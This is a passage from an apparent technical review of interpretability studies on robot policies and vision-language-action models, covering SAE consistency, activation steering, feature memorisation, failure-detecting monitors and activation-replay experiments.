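| Layer and SAE size | Pairs that passed | Features whose match passed in all four other SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6, 6,144 features | 12% | 8% |
| SigLIP, layer 11, 6,144 features | 41% | 33% |
| DINOv2, layer 11, 3,072 features | 70% | 58% |

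No pair passed when Li shuffled the matches, so the agreement is not a coincidence. But at DINOv2's layer 6, 208 of the 512 pairs with closely matching directions failed. Replacing the single match with a weighted sum of many features from the other SAE only raised the number of passes from 304 to 345 out of 2,560.

Robot policies raise the same problem, as Jin and colleagues found when they retrained their SAEs on VLAs. To compare policies fairly, a researcher needs several SAEs for each policy. A difference between policies is informative only if it is clearly larger than the difference between SAEs trained on the same policy. Simulators reduce some of this difficulty because researchers can probe every copy for the same known quantity, such as foot contact.

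### A worm's wiring in a fly's body

A hundred networks can behave alike and even share internal patterns for reasons unrelated to the proposed mechanism. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) built a deliberately absurd example by connecting a simulated nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, based on its known wiring diagram of 302 neurons, to a simulated fruit fly.

The fly's 148 body sensors fed into the worm's 82 sensory neurons through random connections. A separate artificial network, the decoder, read the worm's motor neurons and set 42 torques in the fly's legs. The researchers trained only the decoder, using reinforcement learning to imitate recordings of real flies walking. Although worms have no legs, the fly walked with leg coordination and joint movements close to those of real flies.

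The worm's wiring explains none of this skill. Brunton and colleagues argue that a randomly connected recurrent network would have worked equally well, because all the learning happened in the decoder. The simulated neurons showed regular cycles of activity only because the fly's legs moved in cycles and the sensors passed this rhythm to them.

The paper's warning is about models of animals, where the question is whether a simulation works like a real nervous system. A robot policy doesn't have to work like any other system, and researchers can inspect and change all of its weights, so they have much better evidence than behaviour alone. The warning does apply to explanations of a policy, because they are models too. A decision tree that reproduces a policy's gait may use none of the policy's computations.

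Training a hundred decoders from different seeds would not have exposed the problem. Every copy would have contained the same worm wiring, and the neurons in that wiring would probably have cycled with the legs in every copy that walked. Replacing the wiring with random connections would be a better test. If the fly then learned to walk just as well, the wiring could not be the reason for its skill. The same kind of control would help test claims about loops in a policy's memory.

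### Using the copies as a test

Retraining from many seeds is most useful once a researcher has an explanation precise enough to be proven wrong. For the HalfCheetah policy, Yasui and colleagues proposed that pitching speed determines which of two routes the gait takes. A researcher could predict the effect of changing that speed at the branching point, then train 100 new policies and test the prediction on all that have a similar branch. If the prediction held in 95% of those policies, the rule would be a common result of training this body with this method. If it held in 60%, the researcher could look for what separates the two groups, such as a different landing posture or a chance event early in training.

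Neither result would show how the weights use pitching speed to select the route. Someone would still have to trace that computation in at least one network, and being able to retrain with little compute doesn't make that easier.

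## What has been found inside large robot policies?

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is too large to retrain a hundred times or to check unit by unit. Even SmolVLA, one of the smaller ones, has 450 million parameters, about 6,000 times as many as the HalfCheetah policy that Yasui and colleagues studied. But a VLA contains most of a language model, so researchers can study it using its vocabulary and other tools built for language models.

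### How a VLA produces an action

OpenVLA has the simpler of two common designs. Its vision encoders turn a camera image into tokens. The language model Llama 2 takes these tokens together with those of the instruction, then generates seven action tokens one at a time, as it would generate text.

π0.5 divides the work between two transformers with 18 layers each. PaliGemma, a vision-language model, processes the images and the instruction. A smaller transformer, the action expert, attends to PaliGemma's tokens at every layer and produces the movements by flow matching. It starts with a chunk of 50 random actions, a, and refines the whole chunk in ten steps:

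a ← a + 0.1 v(a, scene)

Here v is the expert's output, the direction in which to change the chunk. The robot carries out the first few actions, and then the model takes in new images and starts again.

OpenVLA uses one vocabulary and one stream of activations for both words and actions. In π0.5, researchers can apply language-model interpretability tools to PaliGemma, the vision-language component, but the separate action expert's activations produce only numerical actions.

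### Steering with words

*Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* takes its names for internal directions from the text vocabulary. The output of a transformer's feed-forward layer is a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

FFN(x) = Σ_i f_i(x) w_i

The weight f_i(x) is the activation of neuron i, and w_i is a vector in the same space as the model's final output. Multiplying w_i by the unembedding matrix therefore gives every token a score, as in the logit lens. One such vector in PaliGemma gives high scores to words for computer mice and keyboards.

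The researchers took ten random vectors from each layer of PaliGemma and of π0, a vision-language-action model built on it. They counted a vector as having a pattern if at least 4 of its 30 top tokens had something in common. Patterns were about as frequent in π0 as in PaliGemma, so training on robot actions had not removed the organisation that came from language. Action tokens appeared among the top tokens at every layer, most often at the last.

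To steer a policy, the researchers chose neurons whose top tokens suggested a concept such as "slow" and fixed their activations at a constant value. In simulation, activating "fast" neurons made OpenVLA's gripper move 28% farther on average than activating "slow" ones. Activating "up" neurons only in the early layers had almost no effect, while activating them only in the late layers worked nearly as well as activating them in all layers.

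On a real arm running π0-FAST, which outputs its actions as tokens, intervening on "low" neurons reduced how high the robot lifted a toy, and intervening on "slow" neurons reduced the commanded speed. Intervening on "high" and "fast" neurons gave about the same results as no intervention. In the speed test, the robot carried out only the unedited actions, and the researchers measured what the edited model would have commanded at each step. The test therefore shows an immediate effect on the commanded speed, but it doesn't show that the robot would move more slowly over a whole episode.

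### Steering with labelled examples

In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) first choose a quantity they want to control, then train a linear probe to predict it from one layer's activations, averaged over all tokens. They call this probe an observer.

Suppose the robot should lift an object by at most 10 cm and the observer's estimate is 14 cm. The controller then adds to every token the smallest change that lowers the estimate by 4 cm, calculated the same way as the edits to position probes described earlier. When the estimate is within the limit, the controller does nothing. The guarantee covers only the observer's estimate, so the researchers had to measure the robot's behaviour separately.

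The experiments tested four preferences with π0.5, one in simulation and three on a real arm. The table shows how often the robot followed them.

| Preferred behaviour | No edit | Changed instruction | Neurons named by words | Observer and controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp a wine bottle at its base (simulated) | 28% | 40% | 3% | 73% |
| Grasp a mug of coffee by its handle | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
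| Pick a banana, not a fork, for a blender | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Pick a glass bowl, not a plastic one, for an oven | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

The controller added only about 1% to the computing time. The comparison with the word-based method favours the controller, because its observers learned from labelled episodes of the unedited policy, while the word-based method uses no robot data to choose its neurons. Successful control doesn't explain why π0.5 usually grasps the mug by its rim. Clipping the commanded motion also worked well for limiting lifting height, and required no access to the model's internals.

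The same study compared designs by training observers on four VLAs. The observers recovered the gripper's position from all four, with an R² between 0.81 and 1.00, but recovered upcoming actions less accurately. An ICML conference abstract by Buurmeijer and colleagues describes action features as poorly linearly separable in OpenVLA, in contrast to π0.5. The full paper finds linearly readable information in both designs, and a larger difference between simulated and real data than between architectures. It tested OpenVLA only on real recordings, with one camera image and no joint readings, so the two models were not tested on the same task.

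### Are most features memorised?

Probes and word-based neurons reveal concepts that researchers already have labels or words for. Swann and colleagues used SAEs to look for features without relying on labels or words, in OpenVLA and two versions of π0.5. One version was fine-tuned on LIBERO's simulated tasks and the other on DROID, a varied collection of demonstrations on real robots.

The researchers averaged the activations of all tokens at each time step into one vector, trained SAEs on these vectors, and inspected 20 random features from each of six layers. They judged 95 of the 120 features interpretable, meaning that the feature's activity consistently matched an event or a visual state. But a feature that responds to a single training episode can meet this definition, so they also asked how many features were general.

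For this they measured four properties of each feature: the average number of times it switches on per episode in which it is active (o), the share of episodes in which it is active (c), its average peak activation (a), and the average share of an episode that each burst lasts (r). They then labelled 30 features by hand for each dataset, half as general and half as memorised, and fitted a logistic classifier. For LIBERO it is

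P(general) = σ(−4.20 + 1.89o + 1.80c + 0.52a − 0.36r)

where σ turns any number into a probability. By this measure, 97.4% of the features in π0.5's vision-language layers were memorised after training on LIBERO, and 89.2% after training on DROID. For OpenVLA the figure was 99.6%.

The formula explains part of this result. One feature became active in 73% of LIBERO episodes, always near the start, when the arm was in its home position, so it is plainly not specific to one episode. But with o = 1, c = 0.732, a = 0.037 and r = 0.127, the formula gives it only a 0.27 probability of being general. If it had switched on twice per episode, the probability would have been 0.71. In the DROID version, the classifier also rejected a feature for grasping many kinds of lids, because few episodes involve lids.

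Swann and colleagues acknowledge that they probably undercount general features. Their classifier got nearly all of its 30 examples right in cross-validation, but they had left out ambiguous features when labelling, so this result is weak evidence of how it handles borderline cases. The lower figure for DROID is consistent with their conclusion that varied data produce more general features, but the two versions of π0.5 also had separate classifiers, which may account for some of the difference.

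Some of the general features clearly influence behaviour. Adding the direction of a feature normally active just before a grasp made the robot hover above the object without picking it up. Adding the direction of a feature for carrying made the robot skip the grasp and move straight to the destination. Many other features with clear meanings had weak or unpredictable effects.

### Names that have to hold on new episodes

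*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* argues that the memorisation finding depends on averaging the tokens and naming features by hand. Its method, MIND, trains an SAE on every token separately. It names features with the rule described earlier, matching them to concepts the simulator records and repeating the test on new episodes.

For a feature and a concept, let F be the set of activation vectors on which the feature fires and X the set on which the concept is true. The rule uses two scores:

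precision = |F ∩ X| / |F|

recall = |F ∩ X| / |X|

A feature can be named after a concept if it fires at least 50 times and matches the concept with a precision of at least 0.9 and a recall of at least 0.05. If several concepts qualify, the one with the highest recall becomes the name. For example, suppose a feature fires 200 times, and the gripper is about to close in 188 of those cases and in 1,000 cases overall. The feature's precision for "gripper closing next" is 0.94 and its recall is 0.19. Because the recall threshold is low, a feature with this name may miss most occasions on which the gripper closes.

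The researchers tested whether OpenVLA's named features influence its actions by holding one feature at a time at 1.5 times its highest recorded activation during full episodes. For twelve of fourteen motion concepts, the share of steps in the named direction rose from at most 25% to at least 92%. Random activation directions and other features, set to comparable strengths, never raised that share by more than 8 percentage points. The two exceptions, both features for moving down, had weaker effects.

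In π0.5, the same test moved the arm the wrong way. Holding a feature named for movement along +x reduced the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%. Probes trained with labels gave the same reversal, so the naming rule isn't the cause. One possible explanation is that the expert refines a draft of its own actions. The feature may indicate that the draft already contains movement along +x, and strengthening the feature may then make the expert correct in the opposite direction. The MolmoBot study found a similar reversal when it edited the wrist angle, but nobody has tested this explanation for π0.5.

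MIND also uses the named features to detect failures. For each one, a monitor records whether it is on, how often it has been on over three recent time windows, and how often it has switched. These numbers form a vector z, and the monitor raises an alarm when the score

s = w · z + w₀

stays above a threshold for three frames. Because the score is a sum, the researchers can calculate how much each concept contributed to an alarm. If "gripper closing next" is on while "gripper near the bowl" is off, for instance, the alarm points to a decision to close too early.

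For π0.5 in simulation, the monitor restricted to named features had an AUROC of 0.991, compared with 0.988 for a monitor that used all the activations. It caught 99% of failures, compared with 95%, and raised half as many false alarms. On a real arm, its AUROC was only 0.70 for one task and 0.60 for the other, no better than with all the activations, and neither result was clearly above chance. The operator had stopped failing attempts after about two seconds, which left little to detect. Restricting a monitor to named features therefore seems to reduce accuracy very little, but the explanation can be wrong even when the alarm is correct. In the OpenVLA cases, the explanations identified the type of failure in only 15 of 48.

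### What remains in dispute

MIND shows that some features in OpenVLA keep their meaning across episodes, but it doesn't overturn the finding that most features are narrow. At most 59 of the 16,384 features in each of its OpenVLA dictionaries had names that held for new starting positions. That is about 0.4%, close to the share that Swann and colleagues classed as general. The count leaves out features for properties that hold across many image patches or action tokens. The remaining features may represent things that are missing from MIND's list, so the lack of a name is not evidence of memorisation.

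MIND's test on a new task is also easier than it sounds, because the ten tasks within each of the three LIBERO suites used for OpenVLA share a scene. The tenth task was new to the SAE and the naming rule, but its scene was not. A feature tied to that scene could pass the test, even though Swann and colleagues might reasonably call it memorised.

Swann and colleagues trained SAEs on partly separated tokens, with one vector for each camera and one for each word. They found these SAEs harder to interpret, with fewer than ten general features per layer. They still averaged the patches within each image, so this result doesn't settle whether averaging was the problem. The direct test would be to apply both the classifier and the naming rule to one set of features, and repeat this for a policy trained in many different scenes.

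### An accurate reconstruction can still break a robot

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* supports the objection to averaging. The researchers trained more than 520 SAEs on five VLAs, then ran the models with the SAE's reconstruction in place of the original activations. Some SAEs reconstructed each token's activations separately. Others reconstructed the average over tokens, and the researchers copied that reconstruction to every position. The table shows success rates in simulation, averaged over layers. For models with a separate action generator, the results are for that part.

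| Model | Original | Separate tokens | Averaged tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 89.9% | 81.3% | 3.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.4% | 80.1% | 7.3% |
| X-VLA | 95.2% | 50.6% | 80.4% |
| SmolVLA | 67.3% | 67.2% | 66.4% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 83.9% | 80.0% | 82.6% |

The averaged SAEs for π0.5 explained more than 95% of the variance, yet the robot almost always failed. To see how this can happen, write the activation at position j as

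h_j = m + d_j

where m is the average over all positions and d_j is what distinguishes position j. The averaged SAE receives only m, and its quality score measures only how well it reconstructs m. In π0.5's action expert, each position corresponds to one of the 50 coming actions, so discarding d_j removes much of the difference between approaching an object, grasping it and letting go.

Explained variance is unreliable even when the tokens are separated. In their event-based study, Jin and colleagues found that OpenVLA's success roughly halved when they replaced its activations with reconstructions from an SAE that explained 99.5% of the variance. Explained variance gives most weight to the directions that vary most, but the action may depend on directions that hardly vary. Researchers who report an SAE's quality for a robot should therefore also report how the robot performs with the reconstruction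 in place. Good performance would show that the features retain what the policy needs, but not that they mean anything.

Averaging didn't hurt every model. Three of the VLAs, including OpenVLA-OFT, also didn't collapse when the researchers wrote the averaged reconstruction back as a residual instead of replacing the activation. But in π0.5's vision-language part, averaged reconstructions reduced success to zero at every layer from 0 to 12. Swann and colleagues concentrated on two of these layers, so their features probably summarize each moment and miss much of the information the policy uses. Their steering results show that some of those features are still useful.

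### Replaying one task during another

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* also tests whether policies respond to the objects in front of them or replay movements toward fixed places. The researchers recorded a policy's activations during task A. Then they gave it the scene and instruction of task B and, at every step, overwrote its activations with the recorded ones. To see which task the robot followed, they compared its action a with the actions from ordinary runs of the two tasks:

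Δ = cos(a, a_A) − cos(a, a_B)

A positive value means the action is closer to task A. When the researchers overwrote layers 16 and 17 of π0.5's action expert, the robot followed task A in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. Random vectors of the same size gave results near chance. In SmolVLA, the robot followed task A in 52.1% of episodes.

The researchers repeated the test with π0.5 on a real arm. When they replaced the model's activations with ones recorded during a block-stacking task, the robot stacked blocks in all 26 trials, although it had been told to put a toy in a bowl. The reverse replacement worked in 18 of 26 trials. In another 50 trials, they moved the recorded task's object by 10–15 cm, and the gripper released at the recorded position every time. They conclude that π0.5 has learned "coordinate-bound motor programs" tied to absolute positions in the workspace.

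The experiment supports a narrower conclusion. Layer 17 is the expert's last layer, so once the researchers have overwritten its output for all 50 actions, the new scene has almost no way to influence the movement. The robot would return to the old position even if the earlier layers had located the object correctly and converted its position into motor commands. Every policy has to make that conversion somewhere. When the researchers left the activations alone, the real arm did go to the displaced object.

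Other results suggest that π0.5 uses the positions it sees, though not reliably. In the MIND experiments, researchers moved LIBERO's objects by up to about 12 cm and rotated them, and π0.5 still succeeded in 280 of the first 400 attempts. But a robustness benchmark that the replay study cites reports at most 38% success after objects moved. A better test of where the policy becomes tied to a position would overwrite earlier layers one at a time and find the last point at which the robot can adjust to a moved object.

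The contrast with SmolVLA is also hard to interpret. The researchers attribute it to the way SmolVLA alternates between reading from the vision-language model and processing its own action tokens. But for technical reasons, they replaced only the output of each feed-forward layer in SmolVLA and left the rest of the residual stream intact, which is a weaker intervention. The result for another model, GR00T N1.5, depended on the measure used. The robot followed task A in 57.0% of cases when judged by its actions, but in 6.7% when judged by the gripper's velocity.

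A separate experiment gives clearer evidence about how π0.5 represents the goal. When the researchers replaced the instruction with meaningless filler words, π0.5 completed the chosen task in 12 of 150 attempts. Adding a single vector at layer 2 of PaliGemma, computed from the difference between the real instruction and the filler, raised this to 113. π0.5 succeeded 139 times with the real instruction and 6 times with a vector in a random direction. Similar edits worked in three of the other four VLAs, though some needed a different vector at each word.

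A policy can have a readable goal and still fail to follow the instruction's meaning. When told not to do a task, π0.5 did it anyway in 29 of 30 attempts.

### Models that also predict images

World action models predict future images as well as actions. This could make them easier to interpret, because people can inspect the predicted images and compare them with what happens. But a model could produce plausible images without using those predictions to compute its actions, so a researcher would have to change the model's internal representation of the predicted future and check whether the action changes to match.

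The evidence so far doesn't show that these models are easier to interpret than VLAs. *Beyond Linear Decodability* found only a correlation between probe accuracy and success, and probes can also decode instructions and objects well in ordinary VLAs. The replay study didn't include any models that generate images. Its researchers expect that recorded activations will override a policy less easily if it relies more on the current observation and less on a plan made in advance.

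### Scorecard

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) are clearly easier to interpret than language models on only one measure, the effort of labelling and testing, which simulators reduce. Like those in the earlier scorecard, these ratings are rough because they compare different experiments.

| Yardstick | Language models | VLAs | Main evidence for VLAs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Low | Low | Studies have found separate features and directions, not the full route from image to movement. |
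| Effort | High, but falling | High for SAEs, low for simple probes | The study of five VLAs used about 10,000 GPU-hours; Buurmeijer and colleagues fitted observers from 50 robot episodes per task. |
| Prediction | Good for some single steps, poor for agents | Good for some movements and object choices | Twelve of fourteen motion features moved OpenVLA's arm as named, but features in π0.5 moved it the opposite way. |
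| Naming | High, but easy to overrate | Moderate | People could interpret 95 of 120 sampled features, but few names passed a strict test on new episodes. |
| Transfer | Mixed | Mixed | Two SAEs trained on OpenVLA from different seeds shared 81–83% of their named features, but the effects of edits differ between models. |
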